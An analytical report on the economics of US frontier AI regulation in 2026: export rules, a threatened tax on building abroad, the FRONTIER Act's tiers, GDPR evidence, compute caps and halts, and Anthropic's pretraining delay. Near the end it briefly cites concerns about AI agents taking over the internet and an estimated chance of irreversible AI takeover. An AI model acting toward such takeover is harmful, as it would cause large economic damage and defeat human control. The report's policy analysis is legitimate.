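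It does fit CCIA's assumption that projects relying on loans react first. It also suggests that uncertainty can stop a loan before anyone knows what the rule will cost. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects without a clear way to comply with US rules could struggle to find funding. A published list of conditions might have revived many of the stalled deals.

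Deutscher cites a Financial Times report that at least two chipmakers also suspended some shipments after the rule came out. The former project manager who spoke to Mustaffa thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is one person's guess, and some of that capacity may have been speculative to start with. Data centres that mostly serve social media or online shopping have less to lose.

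After the US put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist on November 24, the Malaysian government told data centre operators not to host them or rent them space. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the country's data centre investment since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. Most of its AI data centres depend on American chips, so the government has little choice but to cooperate with the US.

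### The threatened tax on building abroad

On November 20, 2026, President Trump said at a press conference that US companies building data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He gave no rate or start date. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. He said he would not allow such building, but also that companies could go ahead if they paid. He singled out only one project, in Finland, where Google is planning its investment.

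Little seems to have come so far of Trump's proposed tax on US companies that build data centres abroad. Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, found no such policy in the White House's releases on the day he proposed it, and the administration does not appear to have published one by early December. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress. The administration could act faster by refusing export licences for the chips, although the exemptions it issued the same week made it easier for US companies to build in several countries.

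The tax's drafters would have to specify which data centres it covered. Deutscher notes that US cloud companies already run foreign sites that house large numbers of GPUs alongside ordinary servers, and that some of these sites were built before today's AI models existed. A compute threshold could separate the two, but it would raise the same measurement problems as it would at home.

In Carnegie's default ranking, a 100-megawatt site is worth about $350 million more in the UAE than in the US. If a US licence caused a year's delay, the difference would grow to roughly $890 million. A tax would have to equal nearly a quarter of the site's $3.8 billion construction cost to remove that advantage.

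A tax on that scale could keep companies from leaving, but it would not speed up US licensing. Some projects that would otherwise have moved to Finland or the UAE would be cancelled, or postponed until the licence was granted. Foreign companies would not owe the tax and could build some of the clusters instead, if they could get the chips.

### Which rules could a company escape by moving?

The answer depends on what the legal duty is attached to.

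| The duty applies to | Example | Can a US company avoid it by building abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| The site | US licence to build or switch on a cluster, tariff on imported servers, Singapore's quotas | Yes |
| The company | BIS's 2024 reporting proposal, the threatened tax on building abroad | No, unless it also moves its headquarters or sells the project |
| The chip | Export licences for advanced GPUs | Only by using chips outside US control |
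| The customer | Licence to supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | No, if it uses US chips |
| The model | MONITOR's proposed licence to release advanced models | Probably not, if it wants to release the model in the US |

A licence requirement for US sites is the measure most likely to move investment abroad, but only if it delayed projects by many months or carried a serious risk of refusal. Even then, it would mostly affect sites that companies had not started to build. GPU cloud companies might not move at all. If a lender withdrew from a Texas project because of licensing risk, the borrower would need a new site, a new power contract and probably a new loan before it could build in Finland, so it would more likely cancel the project.

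Reporting rules would drive almost no investment abroad, because complying costs so little and BIS's 2024 proposal also covered foreign branches. Customer checks might cause a provider to lose some renters, but it would not move its cluster.

The US could also apply the conditions of a domestic licence abroad by attaching them to chip exports. A developer that moved to Canada to avoid an audit would then have to accept the same audit to get its GPUs. This works only while the best chips depend on US technology. Chinese companies are designing replacements, and The Next Web mentions a $295 billion Chinese data centre plan drafted to exclude Nvidia. Adding conditions to US chips would give other buyers more reason to consider alternatives.

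## Would the rules favour the largest companies?

Rules with a high threshold, such as the FRONTIER Act, would place most of their cost on the largest AI developers and almost none on small ones. Mid-sized challengers have more to worry about, because a company just over the threshold may pay nearly as much as the largest developers from a far smaller budget. Rules without a threshold are more likely to help incumbents. After Europe's data protection law took effect, investors backed fewer start-ups and one market became more concentrated, though most of that increase faded within months.

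### One cost, three budgets

Suppose complying with a rule costs every developer, large or small, $10 million a year in lawyers, auditors and security staff. The last column uses the earlier estimate of $208 million for a training run of 10^26 operations on rented H100s.

| Developer's yearly budget | $10 million as a share | Could it pay for a run of 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | Easily |
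| $500 million | 2% | Yes, with about 40% of its budget |
| $20 million | 50% | No |

Critics of regulation point to the middle column, where the same rule would take half of the smallest developer's budget but very little of the largest developer's. Defenders of compute thresholds point to the last column, because a rule that starts at 10^26 operations would not apply to the smallest developer.

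In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars, putting them out of reach of academic groups, open-source groups and start-ups. He argues that regulators could then concentrate on five to ten companies, whose compliance costs would be only a small fraction of their development costs. He says his case would weaken if developers found much better algorithms or learned to train across many scattered sites, since smaller groups could then build frontier models too.

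Delay may hurt a challenger more than paperwork does. Under a licence to release models, like the one MONITOR proposes, a company with a $500 million annual budget and no product on sale would spend $125 million during a three-month wait. That is more than 12 times the assumed compliance cost, although its staff could work on the next model in the meantime. An established developer would also have to wait, but it could keep selling its existing models. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of about $11.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

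Large companies can also help write the rules. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week. OpenAI already has to comply with the state laws in force, so federal versions would probably add little to its costs, while a new competitor would have to build a compliance programme from scratch.

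Large developers have also fought regulation, and OpenAI's access to Congress doesn't prove that it got what it wanted. In 2024, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of very large models, and the governor vetoed it. If regulation reliably protected incumbents, the two companies would have had less reason to oppose the bill.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

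The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 is meant to scale duties to the developer's size. The table follows the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
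| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue | Publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit and register with the government |
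| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safety practices are adequate |

Spread evenly over three years, the spending tests come to about $333 million a year for the large tier and $3.3 billion a year for the very large tier. Probably only about five companies would reach the very large tier.

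Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the two kinds of outside review to marking an essay. The large tier's auditor checks that a company has followed its own framework, as a professor might glance at an essay to see that it answers the question. The verification organisation judges whether the framework is good, which takes longer, and reports every six months.

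Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said in the release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office that the bill would leave start-ups alone because it ties coverage to substantial investment in AI development. That is true of the upper tiers, but the base tier has no spending test, so a start-up that managed to train a model with more than 10^26 operations for very little money would still have to publish reports.

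The July bill, as posted on Trahan's website, makes it hard for a company to avoid a tier through accounting. Spending counts whether the company records it as an expense or an investment, and the company must include its affiliates' revenue and spending. But the definition of an affiliate seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers control "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly.

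Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues don't mention the tiers in their December 4 account of the revision, so the dollar amounts above can be attributed only to the July version.

The revised bill would reportedly leave stronger state laws in place, which could matter to challengers. Each extra set of state rules adds a fixed cost, which a company with $10 billion can absorb more easily than one with $500 million. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and an earlier draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to ArcaMax.

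### Challengers just above a line

A $10 million compliance bill would be 3% of annual spending for a developer at the bottom of the large tier, where spending is $333 million a year. It would be 0.3% for a company at the bottom of the very large tier and about 0.03% for Anthropic, based on its operating costs in the first half of 2026.

The tiers would remove most of this gap if the lighter duties cost less. A developer at the bottom of the large tier would bear no more than the 0.3% burden of one at the bottom of the top tier if its framework, audit and reports cost at most $1 million a year. At the lawyer's wage of $157 an hour used earlier, $1 million buys about 6,400 hours, or three full-time staff. Staying within that budget seems achievable for a company that already has a safety team, but nobody has published a price for the audit.

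The July timetable favours companies that are already large. They would have a year from enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor, while a company that became large later would have 90 days from the date it qualified. That company could predict the date, because the test uses rolling totals, but the few qualified auditors might be busy with bigger clients.

The fines could also hurt smaller companies more. Failing to meet the transparency and audit duties could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, and that maximum is the same for companies of every size. A 30-day violation at the maximum would cost $30 million, which is 6% of a $500 million budget but 0.3% of a $10 billion one. A court could set a lower fine for the smaller company, but lenders and investors would probably ask about the maximum.

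The bill gives some challengers an advantage. A developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to fall into the top tier, so King points out that a research company with no revenue could spend well over $10 billion and stay out of it. Under the July wording, it would stay out of the large tier too. King calls this a loophole and wants meeting either test to be enough. For a company deciding whether to enter the market, however, the loophole postpones the heavier duties until it has customers.

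Figure, the robot maker with a $3.5 billion compute commitment, could benefit from this. If its models counted as general-purpose and passed 10^26 operations, it would face only the base tier's duties until its revenue over three years exceeded $50 million.

The base tier will come to cover smaller companies if the threshold stays fixed. A company that owns its Blackwell chips and runs them at a hyperscaler's cost of about $3 per GPU-hour could perform 10^26 operations for roughly $83 million. The bill allows a new Commerce official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, to raise the threshold and requires a review at least every two years.

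LawAI, a legal research institute, accepts that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary but notes that so is setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour instead of 66. It supports using thresholds to keep duties proportionate and agrees that they need updating.

### Open-weight projects

Thousands of people can modify an open-weight model that one developer trained. Under the July bill, the compute used for a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model. The wording leaves unclear whether this covers an original run by somebody else. If it does, a start-up that spends $50,000 adapting an open-weight model whose training compute was above the threshold could become a frontier developer. If it covers only the start-up's own computing, the start-up has no duties.

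The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act are clearer on this point. They generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A similar clause in FRONTIER would protect nearly all small users of open-weight models.

The bill's incident-reporting rules also list "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident but don't define it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them or stop others from removing the safeguards, so it arguably loses control of the model on release. Trahan's summary mentions no exemption for open-weight models.

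These problems were mostly theoretical for the open-weight models of 2024. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the FRONTIER threshold. Projects without a single owner were smaller still. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated across volunteers' hardware on three continents in late 2024, had 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and learned from a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A standard approximation gives:

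training compute = 6 × 10^10 parameters × 10^12 tokens = 6 × 10^22 operations

The FRONTIER threshold is about 1,700 times higher. Better methods for training over the internet would narrow the gap, and it would then matter who counted as the developer. The bill refers to an "entity" that has trained a model or initiated its training, which fits Prime Intellect but not a group of volunteers with no company behind it.

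### Staying below a threshold

Export controls provide the clearest evidence that companies adapt to compute thresholds. In October 2022, the US restricted sales to China of chips that combined high speed with data links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 with the links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, the US tightened the rule to cover the A800 and the H800, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20.

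Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) measured the same behaviour in France, where many labour-law duties begin when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, they found an unusually large number of firms just below that size in data from 1995 to 2007. They estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

A developer would have less to gain by staying below FRONTIER's top tier. A verification team costing $13 million a year, the sum AVERI was seeking for its 14 staff, would cost a company at the threshold 0.4% of its spending. Cutting research to avoid that bill would make little sense in a market growing this fast, though reclassifying some research might make more. The spending test covers development and training but does not mention serving customers, and the same GPUs do both kinds of work. A company near $10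 billion would therefore have a reason to label as much work as possible as inference.

A developer with better algorithms can more easily stay under the compute threshold. King worries that such a developer could be the most advanced in the industry and still have no duties, and he wants Commerce to be able to lower the threshold as well as raise it. If Commerce lowered the threshold, efficient challengers would lose an advantage.

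### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in May 2018, sets rules for collecting and using personal data. It is the best-studied recent case of a costly technology rule, and researchers have measured its effects by comparing European firms with similar firms elsewhere.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud company to study the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. European firms cut their data storage by 26% and their computing by 15% relative to comparable US firms. The paper estimates that the law acted like a 20% rise in the cost of data. The records come from one provider, so some of the drop could be work that firms moved elsewhere.

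Start-up investment fell too. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, found 17.6% fewer weekly deals in Europe than expected from the US trend, and 39.6% less money in the average deal. Their data cover only a few months after the law took effect, when investors were least sure how regulators would apply it. Anything that boosted American funding in those months would also make the European loss look larger.

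Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tested the incumbency argument most directly in *Privacy and Market Concentration*. They tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

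The GDPR percentages should not be applied to a compute threshold. The GDPR covers small shops as well as Google, while FRONTIER would exempt almost everyone. GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, so they grow with the company, unlike FRONTIER's. A 20% rise in an input's cost is also thousands of times larger than the 0.003% that BIS's reporting rule would have added to the cost of a big cluster.

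Commerce's 2024 proposal for customer checks is a closer match, because it would have applied to even the smallest web host. GPU renters may also behave as the websites did, since customers who fear that a supplier will break the rules tend to choose one they already trust. Under a strict licence for clusters, developers signing five-year contracts might pay extra to rent from Amazon or Microsoft. GPU cloud companies, which already face more expensive loans, would then have fewer tenants too.

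## What would a cap or a halt on frontier training do?

A cap on the size of training runs would probably change GPU rental prices very little, because developers could use the same chips for experiments or for serving customers. A halt to all frontier development would free more than half of a typical developer's compute, and rental prices could fall sharply until demand for inference caught up. Limits on chip production or new building would raise rental prices and enrich companies that already own clusters. No government has imposed any of these limits on AI, so nearly all the estimates come from models. The closest precedent is Anthropic's decision to delay one training run by at least six weeks.

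### Why a cap differs from a cost

Every measure discussed so far adds a cost or a delay, which a company with enough money and patience can get past. A cap would set a limit that no company could exceed by paying more.

A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would cost about $1.04 billion on H100s rented at $3 an hour. A rule that added 5% would cost the developer another $52 million, and the run would probably go ahead. Under a cap of 10^26 operations, the developer would spend $208 million on a smaller run and the remaining $832 million on the next best uses, such as more experiments, better training data or more capacity for customers. Most of those also need GPUs.

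A developer's loss from a cap is the difference in value between the model it wanted and whatever it bought instead. That loss is zero if the cap is above anything the developer plans to train, but it could be very large if the cap is just below the compute needed for a much better model. Estimates of compliance costs, like those for reporting rules, can't measure this loss.

If the penalty for exceeding a cap is weak, the cap can also become just another cost, because developers can pay the penalty and exceed the limit. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $129 million a day, so it could afford a fine of $1 million a day.

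### Four things a government could limit

| Limit on | Demand for GPUs | Rents | Existing large sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in one training run | Little change | Slightly lower for the largest connected clusters | Lose some of their advantage over smaller sites |
| Speed of one cluster | Little change | Slightly lower for the largest connected clusters | Owners have to divide them, unless the law exempts them |
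| Total number of chips | Buyers want more than they can get | Higher | Gain until they need new chips |
| New data centres | Falls as buyers run out of places to install chips | Higher | Gain |

The effects in the table are predictions from supply and demand, not observations.

A limit on single training runs would mainly reduce the premium for very large, tightly connected clusters, and would also weaken the case for building larger ones. Belfield cites a projection that, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be possible by 2030 in a data centre drawing five gigawatts. If such a run were forbidden, inference and smaller experiments would have to pay for the whole site.

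A limit on cluster speed would slow large training runs without forbidding them. A cluster with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. Colossus 2, which is nearly 15 times as fast, could do the same work in 25 days. Its owner could comply by dividing it into 15 separate clusters, which could still serve customers. Meta might also have to divide some of the clusters it uses for its recommender systems.

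A quota on chip production would raise rents by making GPUs scarcer. If demand has an elasticity of 1, cutting the stock of GPUs by about 9% would raise rents by about 10%. If rents stayed 10% higher for the life of the 100-megawatt site in the Carnegie model, its value would rise by about 17%, or $1.7 billion. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the owner replaces its chips every four years and would pay more for them under a quota. Chip makers would sell fewer chips but at higher prices, so they might not lose much.

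Stopping new data centres could lower chip prices, because customers would have nowhere to install additional chips, and raise GPU rents, because existing GPUs would become scarcer relative to demand. Total computing power would keep growing for a while, because owners could replace the chips in existing buildings with newer ones. A 150-megawatt site that replaced its H100s with Blackwell chips would gain about two-thirds more computing power without any new power supply.

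### The US proposals

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to a federal cap, with a clause on limits on capability growth and development inputs. Under the wording quoted by Hashim and colleagues, companies would have to "specify" the limits as well as keep to them, which suggests that a company might propose its own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also demand "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

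The account gives no number for any of these limits. The November release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs doesn't mention limits on inputs, and in it Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. The delay before the power took effect could matter as much as the number. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and if the largest cluster keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be about six times as fast by then.

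*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific bill in California, which would limit the percentage of a developer's compute that may go to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The limit would start on April 1, 2027, and cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The bill leaves the percentage blank. From July 2027, a state agency could also limit the pace of AI progress in other ways.

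Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they see several ways around its cap. The cap would not cover work on models below 10^25 operations, and developers could choose how to count operations. A frontier developer might also pass research to start-ups, whose compute would not count towards its cap. That would move GPU demand to smaller companies instead of reducing it. Independent checks on compute use would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

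Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses SB 27, though he says that a year earlier he would have feared a badly run version. He mentions another new California bill, SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium.

The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, earlier proposed limiting the share of compute that developers can use to improve their models in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest version would make developers use all their compute to serve outside customers, which amounts to a pause. A milder version would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving models. Developers would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety research, so it would give them little advantage over rivals.

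These rules depend on who the computing is for, so they avoid the problem that training now includes a lot of inference. A developer could still cheat by paying an outside firm to generate training data. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban purchases of AI-generated data and training on customers' data, and would put auditors inside the companies to check.

### International limits and the markets they would reach

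Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training above a set amount of compute anywhere in the world. Chips could have a built-in limit on operations, need a regularly renewed licence or work only in fixed groups. Governments could also restrict how many chips factories make. According to the paper, some of the hardware isn't ready and the political will may not exist.

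The paper cites 10^20 operations per second for a cluster and 10^25 operations for a training run as example thresholds. Both come from regulatory debates about when to apply closer scrutiny, so they are not settled figures for a ban. As caps, they would affect very different groups. The cluster threshold would apply to companies with more than a billion dollars of hardware, while a run of 10^25 operations costs only about $21 million on rented H100s. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used twice that much compute.

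| Proposal | Limit | Markets directly affected |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | No number stated | Frontier developers |
| SB 27 | Percentage of compute for research, still blank | Developers spending over $1 billion a year |
| AI Futures Project | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety | Frontier developers |
| Cluster figure cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^20 operations per second | Frontier developers, large GPU cloud companies, probably online advertising, and robotics from 2027 |
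| Training figure cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 operations | The above if they train large models, plus well-funded start-ups |
| Hypothetical strict halt | 32 GPUs in one cluster | Universities, start-ups, drug discovery and most GPU rental |

The last row shows that a cap's effect depends heavily on where it is set. A limit of 32 GPUs would stop the start-up from using its 50 rented GPUs as one cluster, and LillyPod has more than 30 times that limit. Even one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks would be illegal without an exemption.

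A cap meant to prevent dangerous models might also have to fall over time, as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. If each year's improvements cut the compute needed by two-thirds, a cap of 10^25 would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, less than DeepSeek used for V3. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could revise the limit, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of compute.

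### How much compute would a cap release?

No frontier developer appears to publish how it divides its compute among final training runs, experiments and inference. The best available figure is Epoch AI's estimate that about 40% of Anthropic's 2025 spending went to inference and 60% to research and training, which includes both experiments and final runs.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that a company makes a frontier training run only once or twice a year, and that each run takes months and a large part of the company's computing power. A run that lasted 90 days and used half of a developer's compute would take up about 12% of the year's total, and two would take up about 25%. A ban on large final runs would free at most that much, and developers would probably use most of it for experiments and smaller models.

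Limits on all research and development would release far more compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had roughly 3.3 million H100 equivalents by Epoch AI's estimates. The next table assumes that OpenAI and xAI divided their compute as Anthropic did and that demand for inference has an elasticity of 1.

| Rule | Share serving customers | Extra compute for customers | Fall in the price of that compute |
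|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | None | None |
| AI Futures Project's 70% minimum | 70% | About 1 million H100 equivalents | 43% |
| Complete halt | 100% | About 2 million H100 equivalents | 60% |

The November 2026 rule on renting to Chinese companies seems to have freed about 300 megawatts, or about 360,000 H100 equivalents if all of it powered recent chips. A halt would free more than five times as much, and that amount would be higher today because these developers have added a lot of hardware since 2025.

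Customers might quickly use all the computing that a complete halt would release. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.7 billion in the second, a factor of 2.5. If demand for computing at the old price grew by that factor, it would absorb all the extra supply. But revenue is an imperfect measure of computing use, and some of the growth probably came from better models. A halt would remove that source of demand while increasing supply, so prices could stay lower for much longer than a quarter.

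### Losses to owners and losses to users

Lower rents move money from owners to users. A company with 100,000 GPUs that rents out 70% of their hours at $10 an hour takes in about $6.1 billion a year. If rents fall by 10%, the owner loses about $610 million and its customers save the same amount. Lenders could lose money if the owner defaulted, but the economy as a whole has not lost $610 million. The economy loses when nobody makes a product that would have been worth more than it cost.

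Under a halt, users would therefore gain from cheaper models but miss out on better ones, a loss that is harder to measure. Suppose the price of inference compute fell by 43%, as under the 70% minimum, and a developer passed on all of the saving. If compute costs equalled 48% of the developer's revenue, as they did at Anthropic in the second quarter, its models would become about 21% cheaper. A business that spent a tenth of its budget on them would save about 2% of its budget. It would still be worse off if the better models would have saved it more than that.

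Switching to Chinese open-weight models might not help. The AI Futures Project expects a US slowdown to slow Chinese developers too, because they learn from American models' output and would have less advanced work to copy or steal.

The effect on developers' shareholders is less clear. Anthropic would still owe money under its non-cancellable compute contracts, about $440 billion by Tully's figures, and would have to find customers for capacity it had intended for research. But an industry-wide halt would stop rivals from releasing better models, so existing ones would keep their value longer. A company that stopped alone would have the same contracts but no protection from better rival models.

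Limits on chips or buildings would have the opposite effect on many of these groups. Owners of existing clusters would charge universities and start-ups higher rents. Construction firms would lose work, and lenders might not recover their money from unfinished sites.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The existing Claude models stayed on sale, and more than 100 technical employees moved to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

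*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve its security and its model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the pause. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic has not published what the delay cost. At second-quarter rates, it spends about $2.6 billion on compute in six weeks. If the new run would have used half of that and the chips sat idle, the company wasted about $1.3 billion. The loss would be much smaller if the chips served customers or ran experiments instead. The company will probably also release the model later. If the model would have raised revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would reduce revenue by about $540 million.

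The delay may do little to slow AI progress, because it applies to only one company and Anthropic kept its current models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction "but not far enough".

Rules on how developers use new models might have a larger effect. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added such waits to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Such a wait would leave almost all GPUs free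 for other work, so it should have little effect on rents.

Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, having dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. This is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading and the same essay also set out Amodei's proposals for new laws. Pringle (2026), in *Hyperscalers have got a huge PR problem with data centers*, reports that the market fell earlier in November after the Democrats' midterm victory, and that analysts linked the fall to expectations of more scrutiny for AI companies. Neither price movement isolates the effect of a cap.

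### Would a halt cause a recession?

Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment manager BlackRock, told CNBC in October 2026 that with a moratorium on data centre building, "we will be in a recession". He was speaking amid growing local opposition to such building. Compute Forecast's *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Warns AI Data Center Halt Risks Recession* (2026) notes that the available reporting does not establish how much the building boom contributes to annual US growth of roughly 3%. Fink has a professional interest, since he has argued that private capital is needed to pay for AI infrastructure.

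A rough calculation suggests that a sudden and complete halt could bring the US close to a recession. The biggest technology companies' $670 billion of spending on clusters in 2026 equals about 2.1% of a $32 trillion economy. Imports make up between 32% and 62% of a data centre's inputs, according to the figures CSIS and CCIA used for tariffs, so the domestic part of the spending equals between 0.8% and 1.4% of GDP.

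Pringle cites Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI-related spending added almost one percentage point to US growth in the first half of 2025. If it still adds one point, growth without that contribution would be 2%. Losing all existing domestic AI-related spending within a year would reduce growth further, to between 0.6% and 1.2%. Falling share prices and job losses at suppliers could then turn slow growth into a recession.

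But a halt would probably not stop all spending at once. If it applied only to new approvals, companies would keep working on sites already under construction, and the typical project takes two years to open. A cap on training would have a much smaller effect than Fink described, because companies could keep building data centres for inference.

Supporters of a slowdown argue that the harm it prevents should be weighed against its costs. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warn that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and ask the US government to support international work on tools for slowing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a September essay that came before Anthropic's delay, Amodei calls for slower progress so that risk prevention can keep up. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled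 *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes Amodei's fear that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage".

Amodei's figure is a worry rather than a forecast, but it can be compared with the cost of a delay or a halt. If such an attack would cost $300 billion, a delay that cost Anthropic $1.8 billion (the idle compute and lost revenue estimated above) would have to lower the chance of the attack by 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. A national halt that cost the economy $250 billion would have to lower it by 83 points, counting this harm alone. Workers and capital would eventually move to other uses, so the lasting cost of a halt could be well below the spending it stopped.

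Many people who want a longer slowdown are worried about outcomes far worse than a recession. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which racing ahead carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and careful regulation reduces it to around 40%, though it says it is highly uncertain about these numbers. Anyone who accepted them would think reducing the risk was worth a recession, while a reader who put the risk near zero would see little reason to accept even a mild one.

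The benefit also depends on whether other developers stop. Amodei considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China.
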